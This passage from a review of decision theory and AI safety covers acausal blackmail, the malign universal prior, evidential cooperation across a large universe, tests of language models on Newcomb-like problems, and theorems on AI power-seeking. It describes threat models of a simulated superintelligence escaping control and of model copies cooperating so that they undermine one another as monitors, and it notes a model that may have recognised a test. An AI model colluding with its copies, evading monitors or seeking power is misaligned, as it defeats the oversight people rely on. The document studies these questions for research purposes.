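His other objection holds under UDT too. Bob would most like Alice to believe the threat without his having to carry it out. If Alice can't tell a Bob who would punish her from a Bob who is bluffing, she is equally likely to help either of them, and the bluffer does better. The threat gives Bob a reason to punish only if Alice knows him well enough to detect a bluff. Programs in a program game can detect bluffs because they read each other's code. Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew a future superintelligence well enough to do this, even if they were trying to be blackmailed.

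Given what people now know about future AIs, there is a short and fairly exact argument against Roko's scenario. Nobody has formalised the wider claim that a good decision theory accepts trades and is immune to blackmail. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody has defined a blackmail-free equilibrium or proved that TDT or UDT would give in to threats.

### Keeping an early AI from thinking about aliens

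A human can't model a superintelligence in detail, but an advanced AI might. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry from a website of explanatory articles on AI alignment, recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about alien civilisations at all. The version on LessWrong gives four dangers:

- The AI might simulate a hostile superintelligence that then escapes from the simulation and takes control.
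- It might decide that it is probably inside a simulation, and that the simulators determine what it will experience next.
- It might predict that some distant AI will do something terrible unless it secretly adopts that AI's goals.
- It might simulate alien minds in enough detail that they are conscious, and so mistreat them.

The worries about simulation and blackmail depend on acausal reasoning, while the other two would remain under CDT. The argument for the rule is that it seems to sacrifice little, because no known task requires a limited AI to think about distant superintelligences. But it would be hard to enforce, because a capable AI would naturally consider why humans have seen no aliens, and its designers would have to stop it from pursuing a question that bears on its picture of the world. The entry gives no method for doing so and no proof that such an AI would be safe.

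### Agents inside a prior

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the authors of the FairBot paper, gave a more detailed version of the simulation worry in a 2016 blog post. It concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, an idealised way of assigning starting probabilities to every possible sequence of data. Each program that could have produced the data gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so short programs dominate. Christiano argued that some of these programs contain agents who could manipulate the predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets the argument out roughly as follows:

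1. A very short program can describe a whole universe with simple laws. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough for one that produces intelligent life.
2. Some of its inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They infer that events in their universe affect the predictions of anyone, in any universe, who uses the prior.
3. They look for worlds where people use the prior to make important decisions, and simulate those worlds.
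4. They arrange for the simplest readable parts of their own universe to display accurate predictions of what such people will observe. Their program gains weight as the predictions come true.
5. At an important moment, they display a false prediction that leads those people to do what they want.

A program that simply describes our world may not be shorter than one that describes another world with a simulation of ours inside it, because the first program must also specify which camera or sensor, out of everything in the universe, the data come from. The manipulators' program can leave out much of that information, because they target only places where someone is making a decision. Xu also supposes that they care only about versions of the prior that favour their own universe, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, and about the one decision in a thousand that matters. Concentrating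 on those cases gives their program an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits, so it could be that much longer than the first program and still have equal weight.

These numbers are guesses, and critics have attacked most of the steps. The inhabitants of a simulated universe can't observe which part of it the program reads out, so it is unclear how they could control the result. Xu answers that they could display their message in many simple places at once, and that they need only beat other programs that predict equally well. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the problem that the manipulators have to understand the prior well enough to control it while using less computing power than the people who run it. A defender replied that such gaps are common, because most problems have both slow and fast solutions.

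A theorem about Solomonoff induction, the method of predicting with this prior, doesn't refute Christiano. It shows that in any world a program can generate, the method predicts as well as the best program does, given enough data, so agents who keep giving false predictions lose their influence. But a reviewer of Xu's essay pointed out that no program can compute Solomonoff induction, so the theorem doesn't cover worlds where someone uses the method and the predictions affect what happens. Those are the worlds the manipulators care about. The theorem also limits the total error but not when the errors come, so an agent could predict honestly for as long as it liked before giving a single false prediction.

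For the same reason, nobody will ever run the prior itself, so the argument matters for AI only if it extends to practical systems. In her review, Vanessa Kosoy argued that it does, and that it threatens any AI that prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to be explained, and can reason about which universes produce intelligent life. To such an AI, "someone is simulating me" explains why it finds itself to be a powerful AI and not a rock. Kosoy left the formal analysis for later.

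Cole Wyeth was at first sceptical but came to accept part of the argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The prior doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, so it gives too much weight to hypotheses that explain why it does. Wyeth still listed many obstacles to manipulation. The manipulators' universe must be simple, produce life fairly quickly and supply enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes. Important moments also become rarer relative to ordinary ones, so if no interference occurs, the probability a predictor assigns to it gradually becomes negligible. Wyeth guessed that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and wasn't sure whether the question matters for alignment.

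A commenter suggested that a better decision theory would remove the threat, since manipulators gain nothing from an agent that refuses to be influenced by them. Another replied that the agent wouldn't experience this as a threat. It would just believe that certain actions lead to disaster, and it has to use its beliefs to choose anything. This reply seems right, though limited, and it means a policy of refusing blackmail can't replace a sound method of forming beliefs.

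The argument has influenced research more than it has influenced deployed systems. For instance, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* assumes that the prior is malign and looks for ways to fix it. Its example is a predictor that people use to learn what someone in a sealed room will write after a year of thought. The prior and the theorem about its accuracy are exact, but nobody has proved that manipulators would gain enough weight to matter.

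### Cooperating across a large universe

Acausal reasoning can also recommend generosity. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) claimed that such reasoning should change how people try to do the most good, a claim he called extraordinary. Later authors call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

Oesterheld begins with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose, without communicating, whether to add $2 to everyone else's payoff or $5 to their own. Each gets $38 if all are generous and $5 if all are selfish. An EDT agent is generous if her own generosity raises the probability that each other player is generous by more than about 13 percentage points, because 19 × $2 × 0.13 is roughly $5.

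The universe is probably very large, and may be infinite. If so, it probably contains many agents who reason as we do but want different things. Suppose you care only about suffering, and your world has little suffering left. You can reduce it by 1 more unit, or do something worth 100 units to distant agents who care about art and discovery. Somewhere, an agent who cares about art has a world full of art and a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. If she thinks as you do, promoting her values is evidence that she will promote yours. Oesterheld concluded that all such agents should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. In practice, he recommended promoting cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection and, perhaps most importantly, making sure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory.

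In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) turns this into a formal bargaining model. He proves Oesterheld's claim that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else. He also proves that any outcome better for everyone than the selfish one is an equilibrium for agents who treat their choices as evidence. So this kind of reasoning is consistent with many different cooperative bargains, as in the folk theorems for programs and commitments.

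The model also corrects an impression that the $2 game might give. With a million players instead of twenty, a tiny correlation would justify generosity, so you might think that a vast universe makes cooperation almost automatic. But if you compromise, that is also evidence that distant agents who share your values will compromise, and you lose what they would have done for you. Both effects grow with the size of the universe. In Treutlein's model, a compromise benefits you when

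(weight on agents with other values) × (what each gives you) > (weight on agents with your values) × (what each gives up)

where the weights are your beliefs about how common each kind of agent is, adjusted for how likely they are to reason as you do. If each side can give the other 100 units at a cost of 1, the trade pays as long as the first weight is more than 1 percent of the second. If each can give only 2 units at a cost of 1, it has to be more than half.

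The benefits of compromise can shrink quickly as you give the other kind of agent less weight. Suppose there are two kinds, and the value of resources spent on a goal grows with their square root. If you think the two kinds are equally common, the best compromise gives half your resources to the other kind's goal and leaves you 41 percent better off. If you give the other kind a weight of one quarter, its goal gets a tenth of your resources and you gain about 5 percent. At a weight of one tenth, you gain about 0.6 percent. The benefits shrink more slowly when returns diminish faster.

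The theorems take these weights as given, and the practical conclusions depend on them. Lukas Finnveden, who lists those conclusions in *Implications of ECL*, estimates that his decisions provide at least 10 percent as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. He therefore thinks that people who mainly want to prevent suffering and people who mainly want a flourishing future should give each other's goals at least a tenth of the weight they give their own. He supports the estimate by noting that the argument for cooperating looks much the same whatever you value. He also gives a counterargument, which is that your choice may provide the most evidence about agents who are especially like you, and those agents may share your values.

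DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AIs. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. Nobody has a way to measure the true figure, but if it were 1 percent instead of 10, most of the trades that Finnveden's estimate supports would no longer be worth making.

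Finnveden's other estimates are just as tentative, as he says himself:

- Work to make misaligned AIs treat alien civilisations better becomes 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. This relies on his intuition that people would care somewhat about alien values even without ECL.
- Preventing human extinction from causes other than AI becomes slightly less valuable, because aliens might settle some of the space that humans would have used. His rough upper limit is a tenfold reduction, but he doubts that the value would fall by even half.
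- Work on alignment keeps most of its value.

He also thinks later generations will be better placed to act on ECL, since they will know more about what other civilisations want. He suggests it might be good to keep early AIs from thinking about these subjects until they and we are more competent. That reconciles Oesterheld's wish for AIs that cooperate across the universe with Arbital's advice that the first ones shouldn't think about it.

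The most visible result so far is more research. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists work on ECL from 2017, 2018 and each year from 2023 to 2025, some of it done at the Center, but says ECL is not currently one of its priorities. Oesterheld's claim about the weighted sum has been confirmed under added assumptions, but the claim that ECL should change anyone's priorities today lacks comparable support because it depends on numbers the mathematics doesn't provide.

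### Ordinary decency

Andrew Critch, who proved the theorem about FairBots with limited proofs, argued in *Acausal normalcy* that careful acausal reasoning mostly supports behaving decently in familiar ways. He thought distant societies were more likely to converge on broad norms, such as respecting one another's boundaries, than to bargain with particular individuals they had simulated. On this view, people don't have to guess what aliens want or worry about distant blackmailers.

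A reader who had reached similar conclusions through ECL asked who belongs to the group that follows these norms. The reader suggested that anyone who tries to exploit the others might automatically drop out of the group, as in ECL, and that differences in who tends to cooperate might rule out some norms. Acting on Critch's view mostly means doing what people already have reason to do, so they lose little if it is wrong. But his argument is informal, and his theorem about programs doesn't show which norms distant societies would share.

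### Refusing threats as a policy

Yudkowsky's 2010 advice to ignore acausal blackmail grew into a general rule. The Alignment Forum recommends credibly committing never to give in to a blackmailer, even when refusing would be worse at the time, because people who refuse receive fewer threats. Yudkowsky also favors resisting because he doesn't want to live in a world where threatening to do whatever a victim most hates is a normal way to negotiate.

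How well the rule works depends on whether blackmailers can tell who follows it. Suppose someone who pays receives ten demands for $100 over her life and loses $1,000. Someone who refuses receives only one demand, and blackmailers carry out half of their threats, each doing $1,000 of damage, so she loses $500 on average. But if blackmailers can't tell that she will refuse, she also receives ten demands and loses $5,000 on average. An AI might prove its policy by showing its code, but a person has only her reputation. The rule is easier to defend when the blackmailer is a distant superintelligence, because of Yudkowsky's point about bluffing.

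No one has stated the rule exactly enough to prove it in general. It needs a definition of blackmail that separates a threat from a hard bargain, and Kokotajlo's two AIs would draw that line in different places. Treutlein's model shows why the good equilibrium that Yudkowsky found obvious may not be the only one. He considers a bargain whose starting point is what would happen if each side chose its default action to pressure the other. Some agents can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated, yet this is still an equilibrium for agents who treat their choices as evidence. Treutlein doubts that coercion should matter in ECL, where nobody makes explicit threats, but he leaves the correct starting point as an open problem.

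## What do tests of today's language models add?

Most of the agents in these arguments are hypothetical, but people can test language models by asking them what to do in Newcomb's problem or having them play games against their own copies. The results bear on two informal predictions. The first is that more capable systems will converge on a single decision theory, a stronger version of the convergence claim from the debate over seed AIs. The second is that a model will keep its decision theory when developers train it for something else.

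### Why developers ask

A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and each copy is in much the same position as the twin in the next room. Copies that treat their own choices as evidence about one another may cooperate without communicating. This helps when they share a task, but it can be a problem when a developer has one copy review another's work, because the developer needs an independent reviewer.

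Ethan Perez and colleagues raised the concern about review in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They had a language model write new variations on Newcomb's problem and found that both models they tested tended to take one box. Those models are long obsolete, but developers still give a similar reason for the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, suggests that models inclined towards EDT might cooperate better among themselves and be harder to use as monitors of each other. Other agents might also find it easier to cooperate with them.

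System cards are the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic included a decision theory test in its card for Claude Opus 4.7, but its later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists no section on decision theory, and neither does its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September.

### Separating skill from attitude

A model might take one box because the argument for it is persuasive or because it has misread the problem. In November 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, which tests for both. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the set has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test skill and have correct answers, which a second expert checked. Guessing would get 40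 percent of them right. The other 130 ask about attitude and have no agreed answer.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes one attitude question and one skill question. The attitude question is whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma played by exact copies. The skill question is whether the agent should buy and wear a sleep mask in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

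She might want a mask if she follows EDT. If she can see the contents, her choice gives her no further evidence about them, so she takes both boxes, and a predictor who foresees this leaves out the million. If she can't see the contents, taking one box is again evidence that the million is there. A model can work this out without agreeing with EDT.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher skill scores gave more of EDT's answers to the attitude questions, as did models that did better on a general knowledge test and in a public ranking of chatbots. One possible explanation is that all models lean equally towards EDT, but weaker ones make more mistakes in applying it. If so, overall skill should not help predict a model's answer once you account for how well it understands the particular scenario. The researchers checked this by grouping the questions by scenario, and found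 that overall skill still helped predict the answer.

Anthropic reproduced the link between skill and agreement with EDT in its own recent models. It also found that when a model used more computation on each question, its skill score and its agreement with EDT both tended to rise.

The skill questions are becoming less useful for comparing the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 gets 98 percent of them right. The paper's broader index of reasoning ability includes the skill score but not the attitude questions.

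### The trend across Claude models

The link later turned out to be unusually tight for Anthropic's models. The table gives correlations with how often a model rejects CDT's answers. A correlation of 1 would put all the models on a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Compared with | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the skill questions | 0.97 | 0.55 |
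| Rating in TextArena, a public ranking of chatbots | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Release date | 0.97 (flagship models) | 0.45 |

For all companies together the correlation was 0.80, and it fell only to 0.78 when the authors left out Anthropic's models.

These figures fit the prediction that more capable systems converge. But Anthropic's newer models are both more capable and trained differently, so the correlations can't show that capability is responsible. Anthropic's comparison of effort levels is better evidence on this point, because a model's training is the same however long it spends on a question. The researchers who wrote the question set made a similar comparison for the newest models, but found the results too noisy to be very informative, since extra effort hardly improved the skill scores.

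### EDT or FDT?

Models that converge need not be converging on EDT. FDT gives the same answer as EDT to nearly all of the attitude questions, so a model that favoured FDT would get almost the same score as one that favoured EDT.

In an informal survey in early 2026, the surveyor asked seven models for their "personal answers" to several problems, including the smoking lesion, where the two theories differ on the standard reading. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5. All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem. In the smoking lesion, six chose to smoke, though Kimi reported low confidence in its answer, and Qwen declined to give a personal view.

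FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking. But many defenders of EDT would smoke too. They argue that an agent who already knows how much she wants to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking.

The survey also included Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about belief. Someone puts Beauty to sleep and flips a coin. If it lands heads, he wakes her once. If it lands tails, he wakes her twice and erases her memory of the first waking. All seven models answered that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one third. The main rival answer is one half.

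The surveyor then replaced the million dollars in Newcomb's problem with $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and the surveyor took this as a sign that they had not been reasoning from principle. The arithmetic suggests otherwise. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, the expected payoffs are:

- opaque box only: 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010

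EDT and FDT both recommend taking both boxes here, and would recommend taking only one if the predictor's accuracy were above about 99.95 percent. Grok calculated the same two figures but still took one box.

The survey relied on a few conversations with each model, and the surveyor acknowledged that the word "personal" might have affected the answers. Repeated questioning gives firmer evidence about what models say. When experimenters asked which decision theory is correct, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

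Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's reasoning on the attitude questions. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose FDT's answer ten times. Its choices matched FDT in 100 of the 102 transcripts and EDT in at most 92.

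This is suggestive, but the judgments of what FDT recommends came from the model itself, and no expert checked them. The sample is also limited to cases where the model had brought up FDT or a similar theory.

One of the question set's authors checked Claude Opus 4.7 and found contrary evidence. On 17 questions, the model did not fully agree with EDT. FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can't explain those disagreements. One of the 13 was a disguised version of the smoking lesion problem, in which both theories would in effect smoke but the model abstained.

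The author had set aside other questions that test more than decision theory. One of them asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will learn to behave as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. The set counts this as CDT's answer, but someone who rejects CDT might give it too.

### Why models might lean this way

One explanation is that the arguments against CDT are good and more capable models understand them better. The convergence prediction depends on something like this being true. Other explanations don't depend on who is right about Newcomb's problem.

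Models may have learned the preference from LessWrong, where FDT and UDT are popular, or from text that its users influenced. Commenters suggested that Anthropic trains on more of this material than it used to, and that Chinese companies' models pick up the preference from training on Claude's outputs. This would explain why the trend is strongest in Claude but also appears in other companies' models. LessWrong's influence would also explain why models differ from academic decision theorists, most of whom take both boxes. But no one in the discussion had figures for how much of this text any company uses.

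The effort results count somewhat against this explanation, because thinking longer doesn't add training text, though it does give a model more opportunity to recall what it has read. In one transcript that Anthropic published, Mythos 5 considers the blackmail case in which EDT tells an AI to pay $100 million. The model works through the case correctly and refuses. It also identifies the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that the case comes from, notes that they favour refusing, and writes "The expected answer: No." Reasoning and recall lead to the same answer here, so the transcript can't show which one produced it. Anthropic adds that the model may have chosen this answer partly because it recognised a test.

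Models' answers may also reflect what someone seems to want to hear. In another questionnaire, Fable 5 took both boxes under the standard wording, but took one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. If one added instruction can reverse the answer, a single attitude score leaves out how much the answer depends on the prompt.

Training could also have shaped the preference without anyone intending it. Human raters might reward answers that sound cooperative, and companies increasingly train models in groups that work together. Training otherwise identical models with and without LessWrong text, or with and without group tasks, would help separate these explanations.

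### Training a model towards CDT

Group training can also push in the opposite direction. Anthropic cites Alex Mallen's argument that reinforcement learning might favour CDT because many methods select the actions that cause high reward. The 2026 experiment on Moonshot's model Kimi K2.6 tested a simple case.

In its basic game, two copies of the model each get 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. In one version, the copies are rival vendors who choose whether to hold or cut their prices. Before training, Kimi switched between the two choices at length in this version, then held its price on the grounds that an identical model would do the same.

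The experimenters took 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. They then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and those that scored below it less likely. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect:

- A cooperator meets seven other cooperators and eight defectors, and averages (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15, or about −0.07.
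- A defector meets eight cooperators and seven other defectors, and averages (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15, or about 1.07.

The group's average is 0.5, so training encourages defection. Each answer scores 1 if all 16 cooperate and 0 if all defect. But when all cooperate, none scores above average, so training doesn't reinforce their cooperation.

After 70 rounds of this, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to answer that CDT is the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing with EDT to agreeing with CDT, and two changed the other way. The net change of 22 answers was about 32 percent of those that had agreed only with EDT.

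The earlier theorem about idealised reinforcement learners concerned only which actions they settle on. The experimenters rewarded Kimi only for its choices in games, but its answers to abstract questions changed too.

This refutes the prediction that training doesn't change a model's decision theory, at least as a general rule. It doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary training. The experimenters designed the games so that they could observe the effect with few resources, and they consider it very unlikely that a company would train a commercial model on games that directly match theirs. They also think that deliberate training might easily reverse the change.

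It is also unclear whether Kimi learned CDT or learned to defend defecting. A commenter who prefers FDT thought even FDT should probably recommend defecting in this set-up. That seems plausible if the aim is to score above the group's average, since nobody can do so when everyone gives the same answer. Kimi may have moved toward CDT because it offers the simplest argument for defecting, or because text about the prisoner's dilemma often associates the two.

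Kimi's new answer also depended on the wording of the question. Before training, it never answered that cooperating with a copy was irrational, and afterwards it did so 18 times out of 20. When the experimenters asked instead whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. In its reasoning, it reached LessWrong's conclusion that cooperation is rational.

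### Cooperating with a similar model

A model can endorse FDT and still defect against its copy, so researchers also need to observe what models do. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent. They collected ten answers from each model at each similarity level.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it gave a similarity score, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. These six models reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent.

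Of the other three models, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, even when told the other player was 100 percent similar to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of its answers at a similarity of 80 percent, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o chose roughly at random and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

When models cooperated, they mostly reasoned that cooperating would be best for themselves and seldom cited the good of both players. Up to 96 percent of answers at high similarity used something like Hofstadter's argument. Several models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, which doesn't specify what the other player does the rest of the time.

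With the payoffs used earlier for program games, this can decide whether you should cooperate. Each player gets 3 for joint cooperation and 1 for joint defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. At a score of 50 percent, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. If the other player defects whenever it doesn't match your choice, defecting is worth 1, so you should cooperate. If it does the opposite of your choice in those cases, defecting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4, or 2.5, so you should defect. The score needed for cooperation is one third under the first assumption and two thirds under the second. Most of the models used the first assumption, and a few answers used the second.

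Kundu and colleagues also define an equilibrium for players who reason in this way. Each player assumes that if she changes her strategy, a similar player will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep their current strategy. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and when b is 1 it requires identical players to choose whichever shared strategy is best for them. Several models' choices moved closer to these predictions with more reasoning effort.

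But the models were poor judges of whether a similarity score meant anything. Cooperation hardly changed when the researchers based the score on a different kind of test. Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores, which give an EDT agent no reason to expect the other player's choice to match her own. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models directly compared their reasoning with another model's, they consistently rated the two as highly similar, so their own judgement is a doubtful substitute for a score.

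The behaviour of these nine models gives less support to convergence than the attitude scores do. Some of them are small, cheap models, so part of the variation may come from weaker reasoning. Kimi K2.6 is the only model in both this study and the training experiment. Before training, its behaviour roughly matched its stated views. It cooperated with players it was told were identical, and when it rejected CDT, it mostly favoured FDT or UDT.

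## How often did later formal work confirm the intuition?

The table lists the main claims from the cases above. "First result" means the first serious theorem or exact model that bears on the claim.

| Claim | Made | Action it supported | First result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box against a good predictor | 2009 | Search for a replacement for CDT | 2015 | Confirmed under added assumptions |
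| UDT 1.0 picks the best actions | 2009 | Proposed code for an AI | 2010 | Revised |
| Updateless agents have no reason to rewrite themselves | 2009 | Proposal to build updateless AIs | 2025 | Confirmed under added assumptions |
| CDT agents won't repair their own decision theory | 2015 | MIRI's priority on decision theory | 2024 | Confirmed under added assumptions |
| FDT specifies when a choice bears on a prediction | 2017 | MIRI's replacement for CDT and EDT | None | Still unformalised |
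| A CDT agent will concede $9.99 out of $10 | 2018 | Defence of MIRI's priority | None | Still unformalised |
| Players who reason alike will cooperate, even if they aren't copies | 1985 | Research on program games | 2014 | Revised |
| Bargainers can race into conflict | 2019 | Advice to delay commitments | 2008 | Confirmed under added assumptions |
| Commitment races happen in logical time | 2019 | Advice to think less about rivals at first | None | Still unformalised |
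| Both sides would accept surrogate goals or similar safeguards | 2017 | Requests to AI companies to keep the option open | 2021 | Confirmed under added assumptions |
| A good decision theory ignores acausal blackmail | 2010 | Ban on discussing Roko's post | None | Still unformalised |
| Agents could manipulate the universal prior | 2016 | Research on safer induction | None | Still unformalised |
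| Cooperators in a large universe should maximise one weighted sum | 2017 | Advice on which causes to favour | 2023 | Confirmed under added assumptions |

Of the thirteen claims, six hold under added assumptions, two needed revision and five remain unformalised. None has been confirmed exactly as first stated, and none has been refuted outright. For seven of the eight claims with a formal result, the result came after the claim, with a median delay of six years and a range of one to 29. For the eighth, economists had published their theorem about bargaining eleven years before Kokotajlo's post. The unformalised claims are between seven and sixteen years old.

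The sample is small and hand-picked, and many entries are judgement calls. For example, the 29-year delay for players who reason alike would be shorter if earlier results about exact copies counted. Splitting a claim would also change the totals, as a separate row for agents that are updateless about mathematics would add another "still unformalised". The table leaves out two refuted claims because neither led to an obvious action. These are Nozick's claim about highly accurate predictors and the prediction that training does not change a model's decision theory.

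Four other well-known arguments from AI safety widen the sample a little.

### Must coherent agents maximise expected utility?

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro sketched an argument about consistency that Yudkowsky later developed. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It will pay a penny for each swap, so after three swaps it holds what it started with but is three pence poorer. According to the argument, a similar trick works on any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility. A highly capable AI wouldn't fall for such tricks, so it would behave as if it maximised expected utility, and researchers could model it that way before anyone built it.

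The theorem behind the argument is decades older. It says that an agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when A is likely enough, and worse than B when C is likely enough.
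- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a gamble with some chance of A is better than the same gamble with B in its place.

So the argument needs a way to exploit agents that violate each axiom. Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that nobody has found one for continuity. An AI might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, however small the risk. That violates continuity and may be unwise, but the AI never faces a guaranteed loss.

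The philosopher Elliott Thornley denied in 2023 that the risk of exploitation gives an AI a reason to satisfy completeness, while Bales suspects that it does. An agent with incomplete preferences might have no preference between a job in Rome and a job in Oslo, even when the Rome job comes with an extra £100. It might then swap Rome plus £100 for Oslo, and later swap Oslo for Rome without the money. But it can avoid that loss, without ranking the two jobs, by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up.

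Bales also doubts that competition would remove every weakness of this kind. On a three-person company board, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Majority voting then gives the board circular preferences, yet companies in highly competitive markets still vote this way. Consistent preferences also don't protect anyone from fraudsters who lie or investors who have better information. Finally, any behaviour counts as maximising some utility function, so the theorem predicts little until you know what the agent values.

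Bales leaves room for a weaker claim, that development will push AIs towards consistent preferences, especially where someone is likely to exploit them. The verdict is therefore "revised". The revision applies to the assumption that the threat of exploitation would make AIs satisfy all four axioms, not to the theorem, which nobody had doubted.

### Do most goals favour seeking power?

Omohundro also argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would protect themselves and gather resources, because both help achieve almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and it is one of the two main arguments that advanced AI threatens human survival.

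Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved an early version in 2015, for an agent that divides resources among separate regions. Most later theorems build on a model from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a score. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

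where γ is the weight on later rewards, V* is the best total the agent could achieve from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is an average over possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can remain where it is or move to one other state and remain there, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

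*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses Pac-Man to illustrate what "most goals" means. Pac-Man can turn left and die, or turn right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of them and survival in four. The general theorem covers two actions that lead to separate regions, one of which contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the other. However the rewards are set, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the larger region as the smaller. Shutdown usually leaves the agent only one option, so fewer rearrangements tend to favour it.

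The first theorem applied only to agents that choose perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli replaced that condition with retargetability, meaning that rearranging an input, such as the value of each outcome, can redirect the agent from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. Many imperfect decision procedures qualify, including picking at random, but a procedure that always chooses death does not.

Counting the ways an AI's values could be rearranged tells you about a particular AI only if it could easily have had any of those arrangements. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the inference from such counts. For example, a man who helps an old lady across the road might value helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates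 more rearrangements that favour crime without making him more dangerous.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most rearrangements favour going there. Either the danger is easy to fix, or counting states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do. I find no good reply to this objection for the simple counting argument, though it doesn't undermine the ordinary observation that money and survival are useful.

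Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly vindicates Omohundro. He proves that agents with randomly generated goals are more likely than not to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and something more. But he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose.

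Which of two positions is more powerful can depend on what you want. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, you can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, you can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at one sixth. Someone who would be happy with all but one of the outcomes is certain to get one she likes in the first position, but has a five in six chance in the second. Someone who wants only one outcome has a one in three chance of getting it in the first position and a one in two chance in the second. Tarsney expects this problem to matter less for an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power, because that much power would tempt both kinds of agent.

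Later formal work confirmed that power helps with most goals under added assumptions, mainly that an AI's goals resemble a random draw. No one has proved the claim that worries people, which is that AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

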